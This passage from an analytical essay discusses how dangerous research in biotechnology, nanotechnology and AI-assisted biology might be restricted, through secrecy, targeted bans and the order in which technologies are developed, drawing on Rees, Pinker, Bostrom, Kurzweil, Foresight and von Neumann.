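Rees is nonetheless optimistic about technology. Physics Today's *From Here to Infinity*, a review of one of his later books, notes that he calls himself a techno-optimist, although he was surprised by how many colleagues thought a catastrophe even likelier than he did. In *Hopes and fears for the future of biomedicine*, Rees (2022) called science "our salvation" in the Covid-19 pandemic because vaccines came so quickly. That piece is an extract from his book *If Science Is to Save Us*, which also lists dangers. The Irish Times' *If Science Is to Save Us by Martin Rees* (2022) names a laboratory-made bioweapon and the unregulated growth of artificial intelligence among the ways he thinks science could end human life. The main change over twenty years is that he came to say more about laboratory security and about putting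 useful technology to work, while his doubts about worldwide enforcement stayed the same.

### The bet with Pinker

On Long Bets, a website for public wagers about the future, Rees bet that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than 31 December 2020. By bioerror he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack, and natural pandemics did not count. Rees said he fervently hoped to lose. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings to go to charity.

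Covid-19 easily passed the threshold, so the result depended on the virus's origin. Pinker would win if it had passed to humans from animals, and Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men agreed that they could not dismiss a leak, so they put off settling the bet.

Pinker (2024), in *The inside story of my Covid bio bet*, explained that the bet's original wording had proved too vague to settle, so he and Rees adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, *Health agencies claim COVID lab origin* (2020). According to Ridley, in *Wuhan wager*, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The question resolved as "No" in January 2025, so Pinker won the bet.

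The rule relied on what health agencies were willing to say, which is a poor guide to what happened. Ridley, who believes there was a leak, pointed out that most of the agencies had expressed no view either way. When he asked both men for their opinions, Rees said he thought the odds had tilted towards a laboratory origin. Pinker, who had won but would have deserved to lose if the origin was a laboratory, put the probability of that at 0.6.

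Later assessments have not settled the matter. In *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*, Klepper (2025) reported that the agency had low confidence in this conclusion. The report came after the deadline, and the CIA is not a health agency. A WHO advisory group completed its own assessment in June 2025, and 23 of the group's 27 original members wrote in Nature's *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

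Even a clear result would have been weak evidence of who was right in general, because someone who put the chance of such an event at 10 percent and someone who put it at 40 percent would both have expected it not to happen. The dispute over the origin is more useful, because secrecy caused much of it. Rees and Pinker thought that people would probably never learn the origin, and they blamed the "deliberate opacity" of the Chinese authorities.

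Yet Rees also told Ridley that he hoped the world would never find out what happened in Wuhan. He feared that identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China, and the 2021 essay added that proof of a leak might bring "crippling, overbroad regulation" of research. The fear is reasonable, but if the virus did escape from a laboratory, other laboratories need to know how, or they may repeat the mistake.

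### Information hazards

Rees was treating a true answer as potentially harmful. Bostrom calls this an information hazard, which he defined in 2011 as a risk arising from the spread or potential spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. False rumours can also be dangerous, but they are a different problem because correcting them usually helps.

Bostrom distinguished several forms of information hazard. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could develop without further help, such as the idea that splitting atoms might power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to public information and so shows malicious people which part of it matters.

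The horsepox paper raised concerns about the attention it drew as well as the data it published. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) argued that specialists in synthetic biology already knew that researchers could assemble large poxviruses, because others had assembled far larger genomes. Most people would not have made the connection until news articles explained it. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, suggests that such attention can be dangerous. He wrote that his group had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only when its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Public warnings, including Rees's own, can thus add to the risk they describe, although without them few governments would pay for protection.

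Secrecy makes a discovery harder to misuse. Someone who wants to misuse it has to think of the misuse, learn the method, obtain the materials and carry out the work. If the method is secret, they must rediscover it, and many will fail or give up. Secrecy protects least against a well-funded state, whose scientists can often repeat the research, and against anyone who already has the information.

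Suppose that publishing a result would save 1,000 lives through better medicine but raise the chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. If it raises that chance by more than one in 10,000, publication would be expected to kill more people than it saves. But nobody can measure a change that small in the behaviour of unknown attackers. Withholding a paper is also easier to reverse than publishing it, because a journal can publish a withheld paper later but cannot recall one that has spread. This is a reason to wait when the benefit would be as great later, but a much weaker one when people would die during the delay.

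### Fission results, 1939–40

Physicists tried to keep fission research secret before any government ordered it. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin published evidence that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in New York, saw that if each split released more neutrons, they might split more atoms in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in several countries not to publish measurements of those neutrons.

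Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris declined and published its results in *Nature* in March and April. Within days of the April paper, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about the possibility of nuclear explosives. That one refusal defeated the plan, and physicists elsewhere resumed publishing.

The second attempt at secrecy went better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. Journals recorded when they received each paper and published it with that date after the war, so scientists could keep a discovery secret without losing credit for it. Enrico Fermi, at Szilard's urging, withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite could help to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists obtained a less favourable result and relied on heavy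 water, which was scarce. This probably slowed the German project, which had other problems, but historians disagree about how much.

Secrecy about fission research also alerted the Soviet Union to the bomb project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British work on fission had disappeared from the journals, inferred that the two countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. The Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. That gap roughly fits the mathematician John von Neumann's remark that secrecy in science lasts perhaps half a decade.

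Several circumstances helped the physicists. Only a few dozen laboratories mattered, many of their leaders knew one another, and by 1940 most of those asked to keep quiet wanted the same side to win. Anyone who learned the secrets still needed enormous factories to use them. Biology requires no such factories, as Joy had argued, and Rees and Pinker added that many hundreds of laboratories study dangerous pathogens. A delay of a few years was valuable in a six-year war, but it would help less against a danger with no end date, unless somebody used the time to prepare a defence.

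### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011 a Dutch team and an American team reported that they had made H5N1, a deadly bird flu, spread more easily between mammals. They said the work would help people recognise dangerous natural mutations and prepare vaccines in time. Critics replied that the altered viruses might escape, or that terrorists might copy them.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, examined the manuscripts after they were submitted to *Nature* and *Science*. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. Public health officials and scientists who needed the details would receive them privately.

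No system existed for doing this. Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, send them the material and prevent them from passing it on. International experts convened by the WHO in February 2012 concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. In March the American board considered revised manuscripts and reversed its position, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. Both papers appeared within three months.

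The board intervened too late to protect much. The viruses already existed, so an accident was possible whether or not anyone read about them. Newspapers had reported the central finding, that such viruses could be made, for months, and the argument over censorship gave it far more publicity than two technical papers would normally receive. Redaction could have kept only the remaining details secret. In 2014, the American government turned to the experiments themselves and stopped funding some of them.

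Secrecy could also have damaged trust between countries. Research on H5N1 relies on samples from places where the virus circulates. Indonesia had stopped sharing its samples freely a few years earlier because it feared that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. In 2011, WHO members had agreed on a system under which countries share flu viruses and receive some of the benefits. If wealthy countries had then kept the results of such research to themselves, they would have given other countries a reason to withdraw.

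### The coronavirus genome, 2020

A Shanghai team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen sequenced the genome of the new coronavirus in the first days of 2020. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish anything about the outbreak without permission. On 11 January Edward Holmes, a collaborator in Sydney, posted the genome on a public website with Zhang's agreement. The authorities closed Zhang's laboratory the next day for what they called "rectification".

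Vaccine designers could begin at once because the newest methods required only the virus's genetic sequence, not a sample. Scientists at the American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled their vaccine's design by 13 January, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Laboratories around the world also used the sequence to develop tests.

Ridley gives about 1.4 million confirmed deaths for the second half of 2020, or more than 50,000 a week. A week's delay in releasing the genome would not have caused that many deaths, since trials and manufacturing took up most of the time before vaccination. But if it had delayed vaccination by even a tenth of a week, thousands more people would have died at that rate.

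Withholding the genome would have prevented very little misuse, because the virus was already spreading from person to person. Defenders need information about an existing, growing threat immediately, and attackers gain little from it. The important difference is that the bird flu papers described a threat that did not yet exist, and publishing such work may help to create the threat. The bird flu researchers answered that their mutations could arise in nature at any time, which would make their case similar to that of the genome. The strength of this argument depends on how likely those mutations were, which nobody knew.

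### Data for biological AI models

The same choice now arises in artificial intelligence. Some AI models learn from large collections of genetic sequences, much as chatbots learn from text, and can predict the effects of a mutation or propose new sequences. They may speed up drug and vaccine design, but biosecurity researchers worry that they could also help people design dangerous pathogens.

One response is to leave certain data out of the training. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model that the American non-profit Arc Institute released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As intended, the model performed poorly on those viruses. But anyone can download the model, and the missing genomes are in public databases, so other people can train it further on them. The exclusion makes misuse require more skill and effort but doesn't rule it out.

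Other proposals concern the data themselves. One group of researchers has suggested "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the safety levels that biologists use for laboratories. Most biological data would remain open. Controls would apply to the small part that would most help a model learn what makes a pathogen more dangerous, and would be stricter for data of greater concern. Approved scientists could work with the most sensitive data on secure computers but could not take copies away.

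This plan avoids one failure of the bird flu dispute by settling who may have access before a worrying result appears. It would work best for measurements not yet made. Restricting genomes that thousands of people have already downloaded would inconvenience honest researchers and achieve almost nothing else. The restrictions would also make defence harder, because the data that could teach a model how a virus might become more dangerous could also help it predict which vaccines will keep working. The plan's success therefore depends on how quickly the people in charge approve legitimate requests, and on whether scientists in poorer countries can get through the process at all.

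### What secrecy costs

An accident in the Soviet Union shows how much harm secrecy can do. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a secret military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Local doctors treated patients without knowing what had happened, and foreign scientists could not investigate the cause. American officials correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. The two governments argued about the outbreak until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

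Openness would have helped the victims and exposed a forbidden programme. Secrecy can do damage even when the hidden work is legal. Research on defending against a biological weapon may look to outsiders much like research on making one. A government that hides such work gives its rivals reason to assume that it is making weapons and to begin programmes of their own, so more laboratories handle dangerous organisms. The scientists also lose outside critics who might have told them that an experiment was badly designed or not worth the risk.

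Rees's two concerns conflict because independent monitoring requires laboratories to disclose what they hold, how they contain it and what has gone wrong, while secrecy gives them an excuse to disclose none of it. The conflict is manageable if secrecy covers only information such as instructions for making a virus. Inspectors can check a laboratory's ventilation and accident records and publish their findings without revealing those instructions. A rule that protected only such information would have left Soviet officials no grounds for concealing the Sverdlovsk leak, though they could still have lied about it.

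## The transhumanist case for restricting some technologies and speeding up others

Rees doubted that anyone could enforce a worldwide halt to dangerous research. Many of the transhumanists who answered Joy shared this doubt, but they offered a more systematic alternative. The Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom and many others wrote, summarizes that alternative. The association Humanity+ now publishes the FAQ on its website, *What is Transhumanism?*. The FAQ opposes government bans on whole fields of technology, even those that might cause extinction, but leaves room for banning some weapons.

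### Objections to a blanket ban

One of the FAQ's five objections to Joy's proposal is that there is no realistic prospect of a worldwide ban. Max More made the same point in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*. He observed that nuclear weapons technology had spread even though it terrifies people and is relatively easy to detect, and asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on technologies that billions of people want. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought coercion would turn it into a dystopia. He understated what nuclear controls have achieved, since only nine countries have the weapons. But those controls work by restricting scarce materials, which Joy himself thought the new technologies would not need.

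A ban would also give up enormous benefits. Elsewhere, the FAQ puts the world's deaths at 150,000 a day and concludes that each week's delay in life-extending technology means a million avoidable deaths. That figure is too high for any real delay, because it counts deaths from every cause and assumes the technology would have prevented them all.

The contributors add that the poorest people may accept more risk from technologies that could improve their lives. This is plausible for a new medicine, which mainly endangers the people who take it. But a risk of extinction also falls on people who never agreed to it, and being willing to risk your own life doesn't give you the right to impose that risk on them.

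The last two objections are that a ban could make the world less safe, by delaying protective uses of the same technologies and by weakening those who obeyed it compared with those who did not. Suppose that law-abiding countries stopped all work on viruses while one government continued in secret. If that government released a new virus, the other countries would have no recent vaccine research to draw on and few experts able to identify it. Even someone who cares only about survival should take these objections seriously.

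These objections are much weaker against narrow bans. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, but the countries that complied had given up only weapons and kept their vaccine laboratories. The cheating therefore left them less exposed than if they had been complying with a ban on all microbiology.

### Bans that inspectors can verify

The FAQ makes an exception for technologies with decisive military uses. A ban on one of them may be the best policy if it is verifiable. If it is not, the contributors would try to make sure that countries "we regard as responsible" develop the technology faster than potential enemies do. They add that a ban may become verifiable later, as surveillance technology or the international system changes. Their objection to bans therefore depends partly on present conditions, and better inspection methods would weaken it.

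The fallback is risky because almost every government regards itself as responsible. If rival governments all followed this advice, they would race each other, and the FAQ itself lists an unstable arms race in nanotechnology as a possible cause of extinction. Bostrom had written in a 2002 paper that each side in such a race might feel compelled to keep building weapons, and that in a crisis each might gain by striking first. In the same paper he recommended a gradual move away from national strength and towards an international security system that could prevent such races. He did not explain how a country could pursue technological superiority over its enemies while persuading them to join that system.

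### Changing the order of invention

Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But he thought people could still influence how quickly different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed an alternative to a general ban, differential technological development, which slows dangerous technologies and speeds up protective ones.

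For nanotechnology, he wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers could obtain offensive ones. He argued that once many people share a technology, stopping its further spread becomes extremely hard. He expected a destructive self-copying robot to be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so without deliberate effort the weapon would probably come first.

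In biotechnology, he would promote research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics. He also thinks governments should delay biological weapons and the means of delivering them for as long as possible.

The advantage of this policy is that it can succeed partially, reducing risk without stopping a dangerous technology for good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapon will be ready in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe in each year between. The total risk over those five years is about 5 percent. If governments delay the weapon by two years and bring the defence forward by two, only one unprotected year remains, and the risk falls to about 1 percent. Suppose instead that a ban stops all research in the field, including work on the defence, and a secret laboratory builds the weapon in year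 20. If the defence still takes 15 years from that point, the total risk is about 14 percent.

A ban that held forever would do better than either, so the comparison depends on how likely bans are to fail. The comparison also assumes that slowing the weapon does not slow the defence. Bostrom recognised that some developments help attackers and defenders equally. He called these neutral for security unless a responsible country made them first, but thought they might still be worth having for other reasons, such as protection from natural hazards.

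Bostrom also gave an example in which vaccination protected poorly. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, to control them as pests, accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the animals it infected. Even among vaccinated mice, half died. He concluded that vaccines will improve but that defence may not always keep pace with attack. Putting vaccines first is a reasonable aim in biology, but it does not guarantee protection, so a government would still have reason to restrict the most dangerous experiments.

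He thought some technologies were worth promoting because they could reduce many risks at once. He named information technology, ways of increasing human intelligence, surveillance and, more controversially, superintelligence, which he wanted to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. He also recommended peace, international cooperation and support for democratic traditions, none of which requires new technology.

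These recommendations follow a rule of thumb that Bostrom called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He distinguished it from maximin, the worst-case rule that Gardiner later used to defend precaution. Bostrom pointed out that some exotic physical event might destroy the Earth tomorrow whatever anyone does, so every option has the same worst outcome. Maximin would then favour whatever is most enjoyable if the world is about to end.

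The joke works against plain maximin, but not against Gardiner's version, which is limited to realistic outcomes. More importantly, maxipok requires at least rough estimates of probability, while Gardiner's rule is for cases where people have no reliable ones. If nobody can say whether a technology is more likely to save humanity or destroy it, people can't use maxipok to decide what to do about it.

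### Five reasons against stopping progress

Bostrom returned to the question a decade later. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risks FAQ*, gave five reasons for not stopping technological progress in general:

- Some technologies reduce risks that come from nature or from other technologies.
- Never developing advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity could not realise its potential without it.
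- People sometimes have good reasons to act that have nothing to do with minimising existential risk.
- Even a great effort to stop progress would probably fail, and the resulting disruption and conflict, or restraint by only some countries, could easily increase the total risk.
- There are more cost-effective ways to reduce existential risk.

The argument from lost potential applies only to a permanent halt, because a twenty-year pause would not forfeit humanity's potential if progress resumed afterwards. The arguments about protective technologies and failed restraint also apply to temporary halts, and they do not depend on any view about humanity's distant future.

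The claim about cost-effectiveness has little support. Later in the same document, Bostrom admits that people know very little about which actions would reduce existential risk, or which would do so most cheaply. His two examples are mapping large asteroids, which would help slightly, and building a staffed underground refuge, stocked for a decade or more, which might allow a small population to survive a plague or a nuclear winter. Either would probably be cheaper than halting all technology. But neither would prevent an engineered plague, so they do not show that restricting the relevant research would be poor value.

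Bostrom then conceded that it makes good sense to try to stop or delay particular technologies or applications, such as biological weapons. He called working out the best technology policy for reducing existential risk "a difficult problem". His five reasons are therefore arguments against the widest possible halt, and someone could accept all of them and still support many narrower bans.

### Kurzweil's fine-grained relinquishment

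The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil tried to say how narrow a ban should be. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he had helped bring the dangers of self-replicating technology to Joy's attention and often defended Joy against people who thought such technology impossible. He also accepted relinquishment "at the right level", but disputed what that level should be.

Kurzweil placed Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, at one extreme, since he wanted to give up modern technology altogether. Kurzweil thought that giving up a field such as nanotechnology was only slightly less sweeping and equally unworkable. Engineers in every industry were making things smaller, through many projects with different aims, and this trend would lead to nanotechnology. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee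 of the US Congress that nobody could stop nanotechnology without stopping nearly all technology, which would require a totalitarian state. He predicted that a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers give up specific dangerous designs, such as machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment or machines that carry their own copying instructions. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle had proposed a safer design, the "broadcast architecture". Each machine would have the equipment to build a copy but would need instructions from a secure central computer, so the operators could stop the copying by ending the transmission.

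Kurzweil acknowledged that this safeguard would not work in biology, because living cells carry their own instructions in their DNA. Yet he told Congress that self-replicating biotechnology was a more immediate danger than self-replicating nanotechnology. His clearest example of narrow restriction therefore applies to machines that nobody has built and does not cover the biotechnology that he thought would threaten people first.

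For biotechnology, he relied more on speeding up defences, especially antiviral drugs. He complained that regulations slow down drug development, while terrorists don't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Because scientists cannot ethically infect people with a deadly agent to test a treatment, he wanted regulators to accept evidence from animals and simulations in such cases, and to go further if necessary. This would save time, but human trials also reveal which drugs don't work, and a government that stockpiled a useless drug might discover the mistake only during an attack.

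Kurzweil took some comfort from computer viruses, which also copy themselves. People initially feared that these viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but in 2000 he estimated their damage at less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people received from computers. He credited the defences developed in response. He answered the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone by saying that people would respond far more intensely to a lethal threat. That may be true, but programmers improved their defences by studying thousands of successful attacks, and a low average loss is not reassuring if a single attack could kill everyone.

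Kurzweil also quoted Kaczynski's claim that modern technology is a unified system, so society cannot keep its good parts and discard the bad ones. He rejected Kaczynski's conclusion but agreed that the benefits and dangers are closely tied together. His own proposal can succeed only where engineers can remove a dangerous feature and keep the useful ones.

### The Foresight guidelines

The rule against machines that copy themselves in nature came from the Foresight Institute. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had warned of gray goo, founded the institute to prepare for nanotechnology. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle trace such safeguards to Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Drexler, Merkle and ten others drafted guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. According to the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines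 for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), the first public version appeared on 14 June 2000, two months after Joy's article in *Wired*.

Joy took part in a discussion of the draft that May and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, which would give them a financial reason to be careful. Foresight Institute then added the idea of cheaper insurance for organisations that could certify their compliance. Joy and his critics evidently agreed on some precautions, though they disagreed about halting research.

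The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in "a natural, uncontrolled environment". Several design rules support it. A machine could depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it would stop working if it escaped. It could also need broadcast instructions or have a fixed expiry date. Designers should encrypt any instructions a machine carries so that one copying error would scramble the whole blueprint. Bacteria evolve because some of their copying errors are harmless or useful, but in these machines every error would be fatal to the copy, so they could not evolve.

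Foresight also wanted to limit the means of developing molecular manufacturing, where possible, to "responsible actors" who had agreed to the guidelines, and it wanted developers to secure their designs against leaks. Finished products could go to anyone, unless access to them threatened global security. For example, a hospital could buy a medical device made in a molecular factory, but not the factory itself.

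These restrictions would barely hinder manufacturers if they had no use for free-living replicators. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, argued that they have none. He defined an autonomous replicator as a device containing the equipment and instructions to make another like itself. A molecular factory could instead use many specialised machines, each performing one step, as on an assembly line. A machine removed from the factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. This makes the proposal a good example of targeted restriction.

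Foresight was more sceptical of legal bans. It argued that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but that under a 99.99 percent effective ban, the remaining 0.01 percent of developers would build the technology anyway. It therefore endorsed no treaty. But the same reasoning counts against Foresight's own voluntary guidelines, which more than 0.01 percent of developers would presumably ignore.

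The guidelines are still useful against accidents, because most engineers would welcome a design that keeps their machines from escaping. They offer little protection against someone who wants to cause a disaster. Bostrom considered deliberate misuse of nanotechnology a greater danger than accidents because good engineering can make accidents very unlikely. Jacobstein accepted that a determined group could get around the safeguards, though with considerable difficulty, and said that society might also need monitoring and a defensive "immune system". The restriction and the protective technology therefore depend on each other.

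By 2006 Jacobstein had also become more open to treaties. He thought it might be appropriate to add particular weapons uses of nanotechnology to existing arms agreements, but not manufacturing itself, which he compared to chemistry rather than to chemical weapons. He admitted that countries would struggle to agree on who counts as responsible. The guidelines had been hard to promote because they openly discussed long-term risks and possible regulation of industry. They remain untested because nobody has yet built a machine of the kind they would forbid.

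### The proactionary principle

Max More wanted a general rule for judging restrictions of every kind. He published a first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. Kurzweil, Freitas and Christine Peterson, who had attended the Monterey workshop, were among the keynote participants. The principle therefore came from much the same circle as the narrow restrictions described above.

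*The Proactionary Principle* (2005) starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. Under the principle, decision-makers should use the best available science, consider every reasonable alternative, count the benefits that a restriction would forgo, and treat natural and technological risks alike. They should consider a restriction only if the potential harm is severe and significantly probable, and should keep it proportionate. If the activity also brings benefits, they should give less weight to harms that people could adapt to. The 2005 revision adds a trigger that would make officials review each decision once conditions might have changed.

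A ban on all nanotechnology would fail this test. Its supporters would have to show that the field's harms were probable and severe enough to outweigh its medical and industrial benefits, although nobody knows yet what most of the research will lead to. More's principle would therefore block almost any ban on an entire field, whereas the strong precautionary principle would block the field itself, because scientists could never prove all of it safe. The result depends on who must provide the proof, since neither side knows enough to provide it.

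Biological weapons are an easier case. The harm is severe, people have used such weapons before, and a ban that permits vaccine research has only minor downsides. Supporters of a ban could easily meet More's burden of proof.

Foresight's rule against free-living replicators passes most of the tests. The worst outcome would be irreversible, nobody could adapt to it, and factories would lose little under the rule. But its supporters could not demonstrate a significant probability of disaster from a machine that nobody has built. They would also have to justify limiting the technology to "responsible actors", since this would shut out other innovators.

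More's criteria also conflict. He tells decision-makers to put known and proven threats before hypothetical ones, and immediate and more certain threats before distant and less certain ones, but also to choose the measure with the highest expected value. Suppose one measure would certainly save 100,000 lives, and another would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people. The second saves a million lives on average, ten times as many, but the preference for proven threats favours the first. All existential catastrophes are hypothetical in this sense, because none has happened, so following the principle literally would usually postpone protection against them.

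Max More favoured compensation and repair over prohibition, and argued that people learn "by acting". This is sensible for a pesticide or a new crop, where a government can pay for damage and change the rules. It fails where a mistake would leave nobody to be compensated or to learn from it, which was Bostrom's reason for rejecting trial and error. More's proactionary principle is therefore most useful as a check on restrictions meant to prevent recoverable harms. It would need an exception for existential risks, just as the precautionary principle needs limits to avoid forbidding everything.

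The burden of proof also affects who bears a risk while people argue about it. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, compared the two principles using fossil fuels. They observed that companies gain from acting early and do not bear all the harm from contamination, while people who may lose clean water have reason to wait for more certainty. More did require officials to consider everyone's interests. But if officials must allow an activity until somebody proves it harmful, people nearby are exposed in the meantime, and they may be the least able to pay for the proof.

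### Fuller's criticism of Bostrom

The sociologist Steve Fuller, a contributor to the IEET, found Bostrom's idea of existential risk "un-transhumanist" and described his outlook as precautionary rather than proactionary. Fuller thought a disaster that killed a substantial part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everybody. He therefore argued that societies should imagine that some disasters have already happened and redesign themselves to carry on.

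Fuller's model was Herman Kahn, an American strategist who planned for life after nuclear war. Fuller credited the threat of such a war with inspiring useful innovations, including the internet, which he traced to the American military's wish to keep scientists in contact after an attack. Preparing for a disaster can thus bring benefits even if it never happens. He also argued that Bostrom underestimates how well people adapt, partly because Bostrom draws too sharp a line between humans and intelligent machines, which might merge.

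Fuller's point about preparation is reasonable, and Bostrom's underground refuge follows the same logic. But this reasoning applies only to disasters from which humanity could recover, which are not existential. The Cold War benefits Fuller mentions also came from preparing for a nuclear war that never happened. Fuller conceded that people who did not survive a radical transition might not share the survivors' favourable view of it, and extinction would leave no survivors to hold that view.

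He was right, however, that Bostrom is precautionary in the sense that Bostrom would restrict some technologies before anyone had proved them harmful. Unlike Joy, Bostrom applies this caution to particular technologies and counts a permanent halt among the dangers. Transhumanists who accept More's burden of proof even when extinction is at risk would oppose some restrictions that Bostrom supports.

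### Where the position overlaps with Rees's

Rees and Bostrom both reject a halt to whole fields and doubt that a worldwide ban on research would hold. They fear accidents as well as attacks, and want to steer technology away from its most dangerous forms. They also agree that scientists should not be the only judges of their own experiments. In 2002 Bostrom proposed a public watchdog that could order an outside review of a hazardous experiment before it took place. He was thinking mainly of particle physics, and he complained that its reviews were improvised and often relied on researchers with a personal stake in going ahead. Rees and Pinker later asked for similar independent monitoring of laboratories that handle lethal pathogens.

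Rees, Foresight and Bostrom agree only partly on secrecy. Rees seriously considered keeping some results from people who might misuse them, and Foresight wanted developers to protect their designs. Bostrom recognised the danger of open publication but doubted in 2002 that anyone could contain the findings of open research in biotechnology or nanotechnology, however grave the threat.

Rees and Bostrom differ more clearly on speeding up protective technologies. Rees welcomed fast vaccines and called for quicker development of clean energy, but his proposals for dangerous research mainly concerned safer laboratories and more careful publication. Bostrom's policy centred on the order in which technologies are invented. If a laboratory were developing a drug against a wide range of viruses, Rees's proposals would make sure it handled its samples safely. Bostrom's would also give it money and staff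 so that the drug was ready before anyone could make a new virus into a weapon.

Bostrom was also willing to go further than Rees to enforce restrictions. He supported promoting surveillance technology and, as a last resort, using force against a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of ending civilisation. Rees expected that some people would evade any rules because worldwide enforcement is difficult.

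Finally, Rees and Bostrom disagree about what a restriction should protect. Rees wanted to spare civilisation a catastrophic setback, and his case for secure laboratories does not depend on humans becoming posthuman. Bostrom also wanted to protect humanity's long-term potential, so he could support long delays to particular technologies only if humanity could still develop advanced technology eventually.

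## Whether dangerous work can be separated from the science around it

Foresight's rule on replicators and Rees's guarded laboratories both depend on people being able to stop or control dangerous work while leaving neighbouring research alone. The mathematician John von Neumann denied that this was possible, half a century before Joy's critics took the same view for granted. In *Can we survive technology?*, published in Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) predicted a crisis as nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate outgrew the nations that would use them. He called banning particularly obnoxious technologies a "pseudosolution".

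### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann thought the sciences were so intertwined that, in the long run, nobody could hold back one part of technological progress without ending all of it. Even in the short run, he wrote, it is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He cited how quickly military secrets get out, and expected any division of subjects into useful and harmful to break down within about ten years.

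Von Neumann thought that a ban on a dangerous technology, unlike a military secret, would have to last. It would also need worldwide enforcement, because harmful techniques have military uses and anyone who broke the ban would gain an advantage. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled their conflicts. His most important objection was that prohibition contradicts the spirit of an industrial civilisation, which he thought would accept a ban only after the disasters it was meant to prevent.

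A restriction that held for several decades without a world government to enforce it, while the surrounding science advanced, would be strong evidence against this argument. Von Neumann's phrase "in the long run" makes his claim somewhat harder to refute, since any ban that still stands might fail later, but his ten-year estimate is definite enough to test. The controls on smallpox virus have lasted decades longer than that, and virology has flourished in the meantime.

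His evidence also supports a narrower conclusion than the one he drew. Military secrecy tries to limit what people know, but most of the restrictions Bostrom and Kurzweil had in mind would stop people from acting on their knowledge. A virologist can read everything published about smallpox without obtaining a sample of the virus. A delay like the one Bostrom wanted for the assembler also does not have to be permanent.

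Von Neumann recommended patience and a long series of small, correct decisions. Deciding case by case which experiments to stop could be part of such a series. Whether this works depends on the criteria for separating those experiments from the rest, and biologists have tried several.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy the result in bacteria. The biochemist Paul Berg recalled on the Nobel Prize website that concern began with a molecule that combined the whole genome of a monkey virus with bacterial genes, and grew once researchers could clone DNA from virtually any organism. Researchers worried that a gene for cancer or drug resistance might escape the laboratory inside a common bacterium.

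Berg met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and their letter appeared in *Science* that July. According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, the group asked for a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and an international conference. The moratorium covered experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Other genetic research could continue. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as universally observed and the first of its kind in the history of science.

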